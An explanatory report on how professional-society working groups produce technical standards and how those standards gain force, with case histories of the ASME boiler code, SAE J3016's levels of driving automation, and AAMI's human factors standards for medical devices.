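# How professional society working groups turned emerging safety concerns into technical standards

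## What is a professional society working group, and how does its document gain force?

A professional society is a membership body of individual practitioners. American examples include SAE (automotive and aerospace engineers), IEEE (electrical and electronics engineers), ASME (mechanical engineers) and the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. These societies hold conferences, publish journals and issue technical documents on matters such as how to build a boiler or how to name the degrees of automation in a car. A small group of volunteers, called a working group, drafts each document. SAE calls this group a task force, and RTCA, which writes guidance for aviation electronics, calls it a special committee. Neither the group nor the society can compel anyone to comply, but for more than a century regulators, insurers and buyers have made such documents binding, in law or in practice.

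### Who sits on the group, and in what kind of body

Members volunteer their time to the society, though their employers usually pay for it. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits the organisations that write standards, and it sorts the members of a voting committee by interest. ANSI (2025) asks developers to consider at least three categories: producers, users and general interest. A member's category depends on the organisation they represent, which may not be their employer, and members must disclose funding from others. ANSI has traditionally considered a committee on a safety standard balanced if no category holds more than a third of the seats. However, nobody has to check whether one interest dominates unless an affected party alleges it in writing. Consumer seats are hard to fill, and since May 2022 ANSI has run a fund to help consumers take part.

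Several other kinds of organisation write standards, and they differ mainly in who their members are. A trade association's members are companies from one industry. The American Boiler Manufacturers Association, for example, adopted an insurer's boiler specifications in 1889, according to Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years*. An industry consortium is a group of firms that pay to work on a particular technology under their own rules. The members of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are national bodies, so an engineer's view counts only after it becomes a country's position. RTCA and the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI) have mixed memberships. RTCA's members are organisations, including public agencies and manufacturers. AAMI has institutional and corporate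 members and follows ANSI's procedures.

### From a worry to a published document

The process usually starts informally, when a few engineers discuss an accident, or a term that people use inconsistently, and take the matter to a standing committee of their society. If the committee agrees, it approves a scope and appoints a task force to write a draft. The larger committee, which includes the drafters, then votes on the draft.

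A society that wants ANSI's approval must also work in public, starting by announcing the project. Anyone who believes the new document would duplicate or contradict an existing American National Standard has 30 days to object in writing. The objector can bring about a meeting within 90 days, but its outcome is not binding. The society releases the draft for public comment, sometimes during the ballot. It must try to resolve every objection and answer each objector in writing. It reports any unresolved objections to the voters, who may then change their votes. If the society makes a substantive change, it must release the text for comment again. An objector who thinks the process is unfair can appeal.

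"Consensus" here requires less agreement than it does in ordinary speech. ANSI's definition, which the Laser Institute of America's *Z136 Consensus Process* quotes, is the agreement of "more than a simple majority, but not necessarily unanimity". Under ANSI's sample voting rule, a majority of the committee must vote, counting abstentions, and two-thirds of those voting yes or no must approve. A committee of thirty could therefore approve a document with eight yes votes if sixteen members voted and four of them abstained. Standards developers set their own thresholds, with ANSI's approval. The duty to answer objections protects a minority more than the voting threshold does.

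*Balance Requirements for Standards Development Organizations* (Baron, Contreras and Larouche, 2021) traces such procedures to antitrust law, international trade law, public procurement and the organisations' own norms. Antitrust law is relevant because a committee of competitors that decides what counts as safe can shut out a rival, and firms have sued over this.

After publication, the committee issues interpretations when users ask what a clause means. Later, the committee revises, reaffirms or withdraws the document.

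### Information report, recommended practice, standard

Societies grade their documents. SAE's types include information reports, recommended practices and technical standards. An information report, the weakest, gathers definitions or reference material without recommending or requiring anything. A recommended practice gives advice, often on a subject where engineers have not yet settled on one method. A standard sets requirements that someone can check. Some standards, called performance standards, specify what a product must achieve, and others, called process standards, specify how a company must develop it.

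The lowest grade is often a sensible place to start, because a committee can publish an information report before its members agree on what anyone should do. In Compliance's *SAE Publishes New J3016 Information Report* records that J3016, the SAE document that defines the levels of driving automation, began that way. The grade describes a document's status when the society issues it, and the document's later influence depends on who adopts it.

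### Routes to force

The most direct route is incorporation by reference, in which a legislature or agency names the private document in a law or regulation and the text becomes part of the law. Ohio does this for boilers in the Ohio Administrative Code's *Accepted engineering practice and approved standards* (2024), which adopts specific editions of ASME's code and of other publications. Because the state names the edition, a private committee cannot change Ohio's law by revising its own text, but the law can lag behind the committee until the state updates its list.

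A regulator can also leave its rule general and name a particular document as an acceptable means of compliance. Applicants may propose another method, but they have to persuade the regulator that it is as good. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does this with DO-178, RTCA's guidance on flight software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does something similar on a larger scale with its list of recognised consensus standards for medical devices. A manufacturer that declares conformity with a listed standard has less to prove about what the standard covers.

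Buyers and insurers can give a code force without a statute. The State of New Jersey advised boiler owners to "always specify A.S.M.E. Code" when buying new or second-hand equipment, which makes the code a term of the contract. Insurers' advice carries weight because they can refuse cover. In 1899 the Factory Mutual Fire Insurance Companies, a group of mill insurers, advised that every contract for electrical work should require strict conformity with the National Electrical Code. They also circulated a list of approved fittings, revised every quarter.

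Finally, courts give a standard force in negligence cases. A court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and a published standard is evidence of what careful engineers do. A maker who fell short of the standard will need to explain why, while compliance is a good but incomplete defence, since a court may find that a whole industry was careless. Ohio's boiler rules apply similar reasoning. They treat conformity with the adopted codes as "prima-facie evidence" of accepted engineering practice, which means it suffices unless somebody produces evidence to the contrary.

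Federal law favors the societies in several of these routes. Section 12(d) of the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 provides that agencies "shall use technical standards" from voluntary consensus bodies to carry out their policies. An agency may depart from this if such a standard would be unlawful or impractical, but it must explain why. Congress passed the Act in February 1996, according to the 1998 version of *Circular A-119* from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The Act made law a policy that OMB had already set out in an earlier version of the circular. In the 2016 revision, OMB still aims to "minimize reliance on government-unique standards" where an existing standard would do. According to ANSI, the policy covers both procurement and regulation.

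Section 12(d) does not oblige an agency to regulate. The duty applies once an agency has decided to act and needs technical content, and a working group with a finished document is then well placed to supply it. ASME's *Standards and Certification Chronology* overstates the circular's effect when it describes it as the moment when the federal government moved "out of the standards writing business", and ASME has an interest in that account because it sells standards.

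### The boiler code, 1905 to 1921

The ASME boiler code passed through nearly all of these stages. At 7:50 on the morning of 20 March 1905 a boiler exploded in R. B. Grover's shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and brought down the roof and all four floors, according to the City of Brockton's *The Grover Disaster* (2018). ASME's *140 Years and Counting* puts the toll at 58 dead and 117 injured. (Some of ASME's own web pages date the explosion to 10 March. The Locomotive's *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (1905), an account that a boiler insurer printed the following month, has the 20th.)

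In the early 1900s, 300 to 400 violent boiler explosions killed 400 to 500 people a year, according to *A Century as a Jurisdiction*, a history by Cook, a California state safety engineer. According to ASME, the Brockton explosion led to legislation because a second Massachusetts shoe factory, in Lynn, blew up in 1906 and the governor then demanded action in his inaugural address. The state set up a five-man Board of Boiler Rules, which published its rules in 1908. Ohio drafted its own law in 1911, a year after an explosion at a tin plate works in Canton killed between fifteen and seventeen people, according to the Farm Collector.

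Separate state laws gave manufacturers a new problem, since a boiler that was legal in one state might be illegal in the next. C. E. Gorton, who chaired a society that campaigned for uniform boiler laws, said he had seen a boiler with twenty-two stamps on it.

ASME's president in 1911, Edward D. Meier, proposed a single code. ASME notes that he also ran a boiler company and was active in the manufacturers' association. The committee dates from 15 September 1911. Its chairman, the consulting engineer John A. Stevens, had served on the Massachusetts board, so he brought a working set of rules. The California Industrial Accident Commission's *Tentative Boiler Safety Orders* (1916) contains the committee's report and the names of its eight members. Three made boilers, and the others were Stevens, a steel producer, an insurance engineer and two professors. By ANSI's present measure, the boiler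 makers had slightly too many seats. An advisory committee of seventeen more engineers represented railroads, boiler users, insurers, and the makers of heating boilers and threshing machines. Neither list includes anyone representing the men who stoked and tended boilers, whereas the Massachusetts board today reserves a seat for an operating engineer.

The work took more than three years and met opposition. According to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*, some manufacturers opposed limits on steam pressure, and railroad managers wanted different inspection requirements from those for stationary boilers. John C. Parker, a Philadelphia engineer in the boiler trade, wrote to the society in 1914 to denounce its "propaganda for state control of boiler design" and accused it of trying to sabotage his company. The committee seems to have had such critics in mind when it wrote in its covering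 letter that it had considered the interests of makers and users and had avoided "departing too widely from present practice". It wrote a separate part for boilers already in service. Four railroad engineers sat on the advisory committee, which approved the rules unanimously.

The committee submitted its report on 13 February 1915, and ASME published it that spring as the 1914 edition, a book of 114 small pages. The letter submitting the report asked for a permanent committee to revise the rules, with meetings at least every two years where all interested parties could speak. By June 1915 ASME had a procedure for interpreting the rules.

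It had no means of enforcement. Adoption went state by state:

- Wisconsin had passed its own code in December 1914. It amended that code in November 1915 to bring it closer to ASME's, according to the Industrial Commission of Wisconsin's *Boiler and Unfired Pressure Vessel Code* (1957).
- California put the entire ASME code into its safety orders from 1 January 1917, with changes to ten paragraphs, all on existing boilers. After that date a new boiler without ASME's stamp needed a special joint inspection and a factor of safety (the margin between bursting pressure and working pressure) of at least six. A boiler built to the code needed five.
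- Maryland told its boiler board in 1920 to make its rules conform to the ASME code wherever state law allowed, as the State of Maryland's *Session Laws, 1920* (1920) show.

Cook reproduces a 1921 comparison in which seven states and the city of Detroit applied ASME's rules to new boilers. Massachusetts still applied its own rules.

Western makers had feared losing their market to eastern firms under a national code, but Cook reports that California's largest manufacturer built more boilers in the three years after adoption than in the ten years before, and 30 per cent more cheaply. Those three years included a wartime boom, so the code does not account for all of the gain. Insurers had their own reason to cooperate, because California exempted insured boilers from the state's annual inspection if the insurer's inspectors held state certificates and followed the state's orders.

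Enforcement became the job of a separate organisation, the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors, which Ohio's chief boiler inspector, Carl Myers, and six other chief inspectors founded in December 1919. Myers later described it as "the enforcement body of the ASME Boiler Code Committee". The Board still argues, in its *Recommended Boiler and Pressure Vessel Safety Legislation*, that guidelines "do little to protect the public unless they are mandated by law". It has an interest in saying so, but the early history of the code supports the claim. According to ASME, 49 of the 50 states and every Canadian province have now adopted parts of the code by law.

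### Four senses of influence

People who call the boiler code influential may mean any of four things, and each needs its own evidence.

- **Other documents use the text.** Wisconsin rewrote its rules to match ASME's.
- **Regulators rely on it.** California and Maryland did, by different legal means.
- **Practice changes.** Manufacturers build differently, or engineers check things that they used to skip. By 1924, Brennan reports, 75 manufacturers had authority to register boilers with the National Board, and 20,000 boilers carried its stamp.
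- **Harm falls.** Fewer people die or suffer injury than would have done without the document.

A document can succeed in one sense and fail in another. Committees may copy a definition for years while engineers work as before, and a firm may change its methods because a customer insists, with no regulator involved. A fall in harm is by far the hardest effect to establish. For example, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company had been inspecting boilers since 1866, and by 1920 its inspectors had made more than 3.8 million internal inspections and condemned nearly 30,000 boilers. Any drop in explosions after 1915 is partly due to those inspections, so comparing the number of explosions before and after the code cannot isolate the code's effect.

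## How did an SAE committee's levels of driving automation become the common language?

SAE's J3016 sorts driving automation into six levels, from Level 0, where a person does all the driving, to Level 5, where a system can drive anywhere a person reasonably could. Carmakers, reporters and governments use its numbers, often without naming the source. Unlike the ASME boiler code, which specified how strong a boiler had to be, J3016 sets no requirements, so a car cannot pass or fail it. It spread quickly, through people copying its vocabulary. SAE published the first version in January 2014, and the US Department of Transportation adopted J3016's definitions in September 2016.

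### Three schemes in 2013

SAE formed its On-Road Automated Driving committee in 2011. Barbara Wendling, then a principal engineer at Mercedes-Benz's North American research company, chaired its task force on definitions. In Gardner Business Media's *Defining What Vehicle Automation Really Means*, she recalls that the committee saw the need for common definitions at once, because engineers, legislators and regulators could not work together on the technology while they used different words for it. In her account, the work began because of this confusion, not because of an accident like the explosion that led to the boiler rules.

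The task force disliked nearly every popular term. "Self-driving" could mean a car with nobody in it or a car whose driver had briefly let go of the wheel. "Autonomous" suggested a machine that sets its own rules, and George Nicols, a later chair of the committee, told Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2022) that J3016 had deprecated the word from the start. The group chose "driving automation", which describes the task a machine takes over rather than the car.

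In *SAE Levels of Driving Automation*, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who sat on the committee, described its members as experts from industry and government. SAE requires them to take part as individuals, not as representatives of their employers. Even so, many of the people who recur in the record worked for carmakers: Wendling for Mercedes-Benz, Nicols for Toyota, and Andy Christensen, who drew the charts, for Nissan. Wendling has acknowledged that the main authors were Americans.

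While the SAE committee was drafting its levels, two public bodies published their own. Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt) defined five categories in a study of the legal consequences of vehicle automation, which appeared in English in July 2013. They ranged from "driver only" to "full automation", in which the system detects its own limits and brings the car to a safe state. BASt had no category for a system that could drive everywhere. The US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), also published five levels in 2013, numbered zero to four. According to the magazine Technology and Society, these were based mainly on the human operator's role in "safety-critical control functions".

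SAE's group built on the German work. According to SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the fourth edition of J3016, the members wanted to start from existing work and change only what they had to. They added a sixth level for a system without limits on where it can drive, renamed the others to make room for it, and supplied definitions and examples.

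SAE International called its first version *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to On-Road Motor Vehicle Automated Driving* (2014). This 12-page information report defined only the top three levels in detail and described the lower ones as points of reference. Level 4 was the highest level on NHTSA's scale but the second highest on SAE's, so for a while anyone who mentioned a Level 4 car had to explain which scale they meant.

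### How the levels work

The levels describe a feature, such as a motorway assistant, while it is switched on. A car may have several features at different levels, so its level at any moment is the level of the feature the driver has engaged.

- **The dynamic driving task** is everything a driver does from moment to moment in traffic: steering, accelerating and braking, watching for objects and events, responding to them, planning manoeuvres, and signalling. Choosing a destination or a departure time falls outside it. The system has to perform its share continuously, which excludes automatic emergency braking and other features that intervene only for a moment.
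- **Object and event detection and response** is the part of the task that most people would call watching the road and reacting.
- **Fallback** is what happens when the system fails or reaches the edge of the conditions it can handle. Somebody or something must then either carry on driving or bring the car to a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that lowers the chance of a crash.
- **The operational design domain** is the set of conditions the maker designed the feature for, such as certain roads, speeds, weather, light or a mapped area.

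The 2021 edition allots these jobs as follows.

| Level | Name in 2021 | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Operational design domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
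| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | A person who must be ready | Limited |
| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

The first step in classifying a driving feature is to check whether it continuously controls steering, speed, or both at once. A feature that drives a car in slow, dense motorway traffic controls both at once, so it is at least Level 2.

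The next question is whether the system also does all the watching and responding. If the person in the driver's seat still has to notice a car cutting in, or a load falling off the truck ahead, the feature is Level 2. General Motors' Super Cruise was Level 2 in 2021 because drivers could take their hands off the wheel but had to keep looking at the road. If the maker has designed the feature to deal with such events unaided, it is at least Level 3, and the person may read while it drives.

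The next question is who provides the fallback. When the jam clears and the feature is about to leave its operational design domain, it alerts the person in the driver's seat and keeps driving for at least several seconds while they take over. Because it depends on that person, it is Level 3. If the maker adds the ability to pull onto the hard shoulder when nobody responds, the feature stays at Level 3 as long as there are places where this would not work, such as a bridge without a shoulder. It becomes Level 4 only when it can always reach a minimal risk condition without help. Level 5 requires an operational design domain without limits, so a feature that works only in motorway jams cannot be Level 5 however well it drives.

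The committee holds that no set of tests can conclusively identify a feature's level, because the level depends on what the manufacturer intended. A prototype designed for Level 4 is therefore Level 4 even while a test driver sits ready to take the wheel. Similarly, a person who falls asleep during Level 3 driving still counts as the one who must be ready to take over.

### Why SAE's version won

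Much of the industry supported SAE's levels very early. *Automated Vehicle Research for Enhanced Safety* (Tellis, Engelman and colleagues, 2016) reports that the international, European and German carmakers' associations all endorsed J3016 after it appeared. But the German association's paper it cites as evidence is dated December 2013, before SAE had published. SAE's own account also differs slightly, saying that the international association adopted BASt's levels, matched the English wording to SAE's and added the sixth level. Either way, the Germans had little to give up, because SAE had based its levels on theirs. The German association began working with BASt to bring the institute's levels into line with SAE's.

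The US regulator did have something to give up, and it had paid for the study that favoured SAE. Tellis and colleagues were writing for a consortium of Ford, General Motors, Mercedes-Benz, Nissan, Toyota and Volkswagen, which NHTSA sponsored to work out detailed descriptions of the levels and possible ways to test them. The project began in November 2013, according to slides from SAE International. The group drew up five factors to judge a scheme by:

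- It should make the respective roles of driver and system unambiguous.
- It should give any system exactly one classification.
- It should let engineers work out requirements and tests when someone first proposes a design.
- It should be simple enough to tell drivers, as well as designers, what the maker expects of them.
- It should not depend on the technology a maker chooses.

The consortium compared the NHTSA, BASt and SAE schemes and concluded that SAE's fit best. That conclusion was hardly independent, since Wendling, Nicols and Christensen are three of the report's thirteen authors. The report explains well why SAE's dividing lines make sense, but it does not assess the other two schemes against each factor. The makers also had a commercial reason to like a purely descriptive document, since their report warns that setting requirements too early could stifle innovation.

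The Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent, published its Federal Automated Vehicles Policy on 20 September 2016. According to Mobility Engineering Technology's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance*, the policy made manufacturers responsible for determining the level of their own systems under SAE's definitions. NHTSA would review the result and tell a manufacturer if it disagreed. The consortium had similarly proposed that developers report the level themselves. Its report is dated March 2016 but reached the public docket that December, three months after the department chose SAE's definitions.

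SAE also made J3016 available for free, although standards bodies commonly charge for their texts. Wendling announced that SAE would offer it licence-free so that legislatures everywhere could use it.

It is hard to say how much each of these things mattered, but several of them stem from an early decision to describe automation without requiring anything. A government could use SAE's terms without adopting any engineering rule, and a manufacturer could accept them without redesigning a car. The drafting principles reflect this decision, calling for a text that is descriptive, defines things by function, and stays close to industry practice and earlier work. A committee that had tried to settle how quickly a Level 3 driver must respond would probably have taken longer and met more opposition.

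### From 12 pages to 52

The second edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2016), came out on 30 September 2016, ten days after the department's policy. SAE upgraded it from an information report to a recommended practice and replaced the first version's vaguer term "driving mode" with "operational design domain". The third edition (SAE International, 2018), published in June 2018, added new terms, a few corrections and more explanation of points that readers often misunderstood.

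SAE worked with ISO, the international standards body, on the fourth edition, published in April 2021. In an interview for SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), Wendling conceded that the earlier text contained a lot of North American jargon, and said the joint group had removed much of it. That August, ISO released a technically equivalent document as ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021).

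Remote help for cars with nobody at the wheel was one of the joint group's hardest problems. Wendling gives the example of a driverless car stuck behind a double-parked vehicle, which it can pass only by crossing a double yellow line. If someone in an operations centre steers the car round with a joystick, that is remote driving, and the system is Level 3. If the person only sends instructions and the car carries out the manoeuvre itself, that is remote assistance, and the system is Level 4, though a passenger might not notice the difference.

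*SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (Eley, King and colleagues, 2024) interprets the document's history as a process of collective learning. At first J3016 gave engineers common terms for technical problems. Later editions paid more attention to the people using the systems, and then to the wider operation around the vehicle, including fleets and remote assistance centres. The sequence of editions fits this account quite well. However, SAE published the study for the tenth anniversary of its own document, and it is harder to show that J3016 helped the technology develop than that the text kept changing as the technology did.

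### What the critics say, and how the committee answers

The most basic complaint about the levels is that they do not show whether a car is safe, and the committee agrees. Its text imposes no requirements, makes no judgement about performance, and is presented as a convention based on reasoned agreement. On that view, a critic may be right that a manufacturer's "Level 4" feature is really Level 3, but wrong to call the feature non-compliant or unsafe for that reason. The fifth edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), published on 20 September 2026, states more directly that the document "is not a safety standard".

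Wendling accepts that the convention could have been different, but defends it as "comprehensive and internally coherent". She also tells critics that "we couldn't even be having these arguments without this framework". That is an overstatement, because BASt and NHTSA had both published frameworks that people could have argued about. Her stronger argument is that regulations and standards need terms with fixed meanings, which anyone who works in the field can learn by reading the document.

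#### A scale or a set of boxes

People read the level numbers as a ladder. *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* (Božović, 2026) treated the top level as the next thing for a robotaxi company to reach. The committee's 2021 text instead describes the levels as nominal, meaning that the numbers are only labels, and rejects the idea that Level 4 is "better" than Level 3 or needs more advanced technology. Its example is that airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 system for open roads in bad weather would be much harder to build.

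However, readers who see the levels as a ladder have some basis for it in the committee's own wording. The same 2021 text lists, among SAE's improvements on the German scheme, distinctions that allow "a step-wise progression through the levels". Tellis and colleagues, including three people involved in J3016, wrote of "step-wise levels of increasing driving automation". The old level names (partial, conditional, high and full) also sound like degrees of one quantity.

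Erik Stayton and Jack Stilgoe, two social researchers who have spent time with developers, argue in *It's Time to Rethink Levels of Automation for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2020) that this does real damage. They say a typology that began as an aid to engineers now serves technology developers far more than the public. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, in *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (2026), trace the trouble to the use of a single number for both what the system can do and what the human must do. They would separate the two and give the public a few named modes without numbers.

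The study's evidence comes mainly from one three-hour workshop with seven European experts, so it cannot show how common any opinion is. The study also examined owners' manuals for several Level 2 systems, including Tesla's Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise, and found that they used the makers' brand names and did not mention the levels. The committee expects manuals to explain what a feature can and cannot do. Drivers apparently encounter the levels in news stories and sales talk instead.

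#### "Level 2+"

Some suppliers now advertise "Level 2+", usually for systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel. Kim and colleagues name ZF and Mobileye. The committee forbids fractions and plus signs. Wendling told her interviewers that there are "no in-betweens" because the person in the driver's seat either has to watch the road or does not. She expects liability and watchful competitors to deter companies from overstating their level. That may stop a firm from calling a Level 2 feature Level 3, but it does little to prevent the use of a plus sign, which suggests greater capability without claiming a higher level.

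Philip Koopman, an engineer who writes about automated vehicle safety, argues almost the opposite on his blog, Safe Autonomy. He wants legislators to define Level 2+ as a Level 2 system that can also handle intersections and interchanges, and to regulate it like Level 3. He argues that both need a person to step in and make that person complacent and slow to react. He also says that SAE never meant the levels as a deployment path, although the numbering suggests one. His *Simplified Proposal for Vehicle Automation Modes*, which has been circulated by PAVE, a campaign that explains automated vehicles to the public, proposes starting again from the driver's point of view.

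The disagreement is about what a level is for. J3016 sorts features by which jobs the driver and the system each do. A system that only keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance from the car ahead therefore belongs with one that can steer through a junction, because the driver must watch in both. The levels do not address how well people can keep watching as the system improves. Carmakers knew of this problem by 2016, when Tellis and colleagues noted that supervising a Level 2 system may not come naturally to drivers and may lead to complacency.

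Brad Templeton goes further still in *NHTSA/SAE's "levels" of robocars may be contributing to highway deaths*, on 4brad. He argues that the levels hold the industry back and may have played a minor part in deaths involving Autopilot. This is conjecture. The nearest evidence is a survey by Harms and colleagues, cited by Kim and colleagues, which found that 92 per cent of European consumers thought they could already buy a self-driving car, before the first Level 3 car had gone on sale in Europe. That shows widespread confusion, but brand names and advertising could have caused it even without J3016.

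#### The carmakers' letter and the new wording

On 17 March 2022, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2022), whose members make nearly 99 per cent of the cars and light trucks sold in the United States, wrote to Nicols about "persistent confusion" between Level 2 and Levels 3 to 5, especially about the responsibility of the person in the driver's seat. The Alliance praised SAE's recent chart and asked for further clarifying material or changes to J3016. It did not blame anyone or discuss the product names that carmakers had chosen.

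The chart was SAE's main effort to reach ordinary drivers. An earlier version used blue and green to separate features that need human supervision from those that do not, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. Under the current wording, reprinted in PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), drivers are driving whenever a support feature is on, even with their feet off the pedals. Wendling admitted that the designers never found a way to draw the most important part, watching and responding.

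She also described J3016 as an engineering standard that is "not really aimed at the general public". Yet one of the committee's six drafting principles is that the text should be useful in law, the media and public discourse as well as engineering.

The September 2026 edition tries to close that gap by replacing the short names with descriptions of what the human has to do. Level 2, formerly "partial driving automation", is now described as driver support for steering and speed "with continual driver supervision necessary". At Level 3 the system drives under defined conditions, but a person must take over after an alert or an obvious fault in the vehicle. At Level 4 nobody needs to take over to reduce risk. SAE says it changed the wording to help people tell the levels apart, and warns that the new descriptions are not the definitions. The change does much of what the carmakers asked for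 in their letter four years earlier, though SAE does not credit the letter. The edition keeps the level numbers, so the levels will still look somewhat like a ladder.

Since 2021, BASt, whose categories SAE originally borrowed, has used the terms assisted, automated and autonomous driving when addressing the public, following the three modes of the European crash-test programme Euro NCAP. But a study by Seppelt and colleagues, which Kim and colleagues also review, tested alternative terms and found no best one for Levels 2, 3 or 4.

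### What binding rules do with the levels

The 2016 American policy was guidance, and SAE insists that its levels are technical, not legal. Lawmakers have mostly adopted SAE's line between a person who is driving and one who is not, and then written their own requirements. The 2021 edition notes that some US states define "autonomous" in a way that roughly matches Level 3 and above. Wendling says that German law already prohibits a Level 3 system from handing control back when time is critical for safety, which turns a design expectation into a legal duty.

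Kim and colleagues observe the same habit among policymakers in general, who use the levels to explain automation to the public but switch to specific functions and requirements when they draft rules. UN vehicle regulations, for instance, have their own category, "driver control assistance systems", for systems that would be Level 2 under SAE's definitions. The category includes hands-off versions and some that can initiate lane changes themselves.

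*Automated driving global code greenlit* (China Daily, 2026) reports that the first global technical regulation on automated driving systems won approval in June 2026. The regulation's term for the systems it covers, "automated driving system," is also J3016's collective name for Levels 3 to 5. However, it is a safety regulation, which J3016 was never intended to be.

China has written its own classification. According to Sina's *自动驾驶国内新标准即将实施,对比国外标准有何不同?* (2026), the industry ministry proposed it, and eleven carmakers and suppliers helped draft it to suit how automated driving is developing there. It is a recommended national standard, so companies may choose whether to follow it. The ministry's safety requirements for automated driving systems, which China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reported in August, are a separate, mandatory standard.

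## How did human factors engineering enter the rules for medical devices?

The doctors and engineers who took up human factors in medicine were worried about injuries that happened when well-trained staff made predictable mistakes with badly designed equipment. On some early anaesthesia machines, for instance, the knobs for nitrous oxide and oxygen were easy to mix up. Weltner (1991), in *“Human Factors” Improve Safety*, compared them to two nearly identical levers that once sat side by side in aircraft cockpits, one for the flaps and the other for the landing gear. The remedy was to give the knobs different shapes and standard positions. Human factors engineering, or usability engineering, means designing equipment around what people can perceive, remember and do.

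### An anaesthesia committee borrows a military standard

Peter Carstensen, a systems engineer who joined the FDA in 1974, dates the beginning to his first year or so there. In *Human Factors Roundtable Part I* (2001), a discussion in the trade magazine MD&DI, he recalled working with the Z79 committee, which had spent years on a standard for anaesthesia gas machines. It had settled about 80 per cent of the requirements and had reached the questions about how people would use the machines. Carstensen showed the members MIL-STD-1472, the US military's standard for designing equipment to suit its operators. He then persuaded the committee's future chairman to ask AAMI for a new committee to write similar guidance for medical equipment in general.

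AAMI approved the new committee's first guidelines in 1988. Matthew Weinger, an anaesthetist who later co-chaired the committee, says in MD&DI's *Human Factors Roundtable Part II* (2001) that about five years of work preceded them, so the group was probably active by 1983. The account of earlier events relies on Carstensen's memory a quarter of a century later.

Around 1984 a serious anaesthesia accident led to congressional hearings. In an interview with Swain (2008), published in *Preaching the Value of Human Factors*, Carstensen recalled that John Villforth, who ran the FDA's device centre, told then-congressman Al Gore that errors in using devices were a major concern. Weinger, who had seen a monitor freeze during an operation, thought computers then made matters worse. Manufacturers were replacing mechanical anaesthesia machines, which had been refined over forty years, with microprocessor-based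 devices whose screens and controls had been refined very little.

### Why the committee separated design advice from process

The committee's documents have confusing numbers, but they fall into two series. One advises on what a good design looks like, and the other describes how to arrive at one.

| Document | Year | Contents | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HE | 1988 | Design advice | HE48 replaced it |
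| HE48 | 1993 | Design advice and a short section on process | HE74 replaced the process section, and HE75 the rest |
| HE74 | 2001 | Process | IEC 62366 replaced it |
| IEC 62366 | 2008 | Process, for use internationally | Now in two parts, a standard and a guidance report |
| HE75 | 2009 | Design advice | Second edition in 2025 |

Much of the 1988 text came from military standards, and the Defense Department adopted it in turn, according to the catalogue entry for AAMI (1989). The borrowed material did not always suit medical devices. Existing guidelines relied on the measurements of women in the armed forces, and many device operators are smaller, so the committee had to allow for them in AAMI's *Human factors engineering guidelines and preferred practices* (1993), the edition known as HE48. Weinger says little design guidance specific to medical devices was public, because companies kept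 what they had learned to themselves. He thought the sections on computer interfaces were among the least well adapted, although computers were causing most of the new problems.

At the 1990 meeting of the Human Factors Society, as HFES was then called, Scott Potter of Ohio State University criticised a new heated humidifier whose simple appearance gave users a false idea of how it worked. According to Weltner, Potter's critique showed that following AAMI's guidelines would not have prevented the flaws, and that avoiding them took experienced practitioners. In 1993 the committee conceded the point, warning that following the guidelines "does NOT guarantee a successful HFE design", and added the section on process.

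The committee then did very little for several years. Carl Pantiskas, who worked for the monitor maker Spacelabs Medical and became co-chair with Weinger, describes its revival in Ergoweb's *New Standard for Ergonomics in Medical Device Design*. At the re-formed committee's first meeting, in June 1998, Carstensen surprised members by reporting that an international working group had proposed a standard for the human factors design process. Pantiskas decided within fifteen minutes that revising HE48 would have to wait. He feared that "a poorly written process standard could close every medical device manufacturer", and he wanted the committee to write a realistic process standard first.

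The FDA wanted the same document for a different reason. Carstensen told Swain that the agency had asked AAMI to hurry because a survey had found that at least half of manufacturers, and perhaps most, "didn't have a clue" how to address their users' needs. His colleague Dick Sawyer had given a more favorable account in 2001, when he said an FDA sampling study suggested that somewhat more than half of companies were doing human factors work, though he could not say how well. If both men meant the same study, they interpreted it differently.

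The committee had good engineering reasons to put process first. Michael Wiklund, a consultant on the committee, said it is very hard to judge a device's usability by looking at it. An inspector can spot characters that are too small, but even a designer who has followed every rule cannot be sure a device is usable until users try it. Rodney Hasler of Alaris Medical Systems, an infusion pump maker, added that devices vary too much for one set of design rules. A committee could write good rules for ventilators alone, but a standard for the whole industry had to describe a design process. AAMI's *Human factors design process for medical devices* (2001), or HE74, is a 40-page standard that lets manufacturers choose their methods and decide how much effort each device needs.

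The AAMI process became international because the IEC was then revising IEC 60601-1, its main safety standard for electrical medical equipment. Carstensen led the IEC group writing a usability supplement. The supplement's own text was only about ten pages long, and the group planned to attach the AAMI process as an annex. He hoped to keep countries from writing separate standards and arguing about the differences years later, as they usually did. An ISO committee wanted to join so that the standard would also cover devices without electrical parts.

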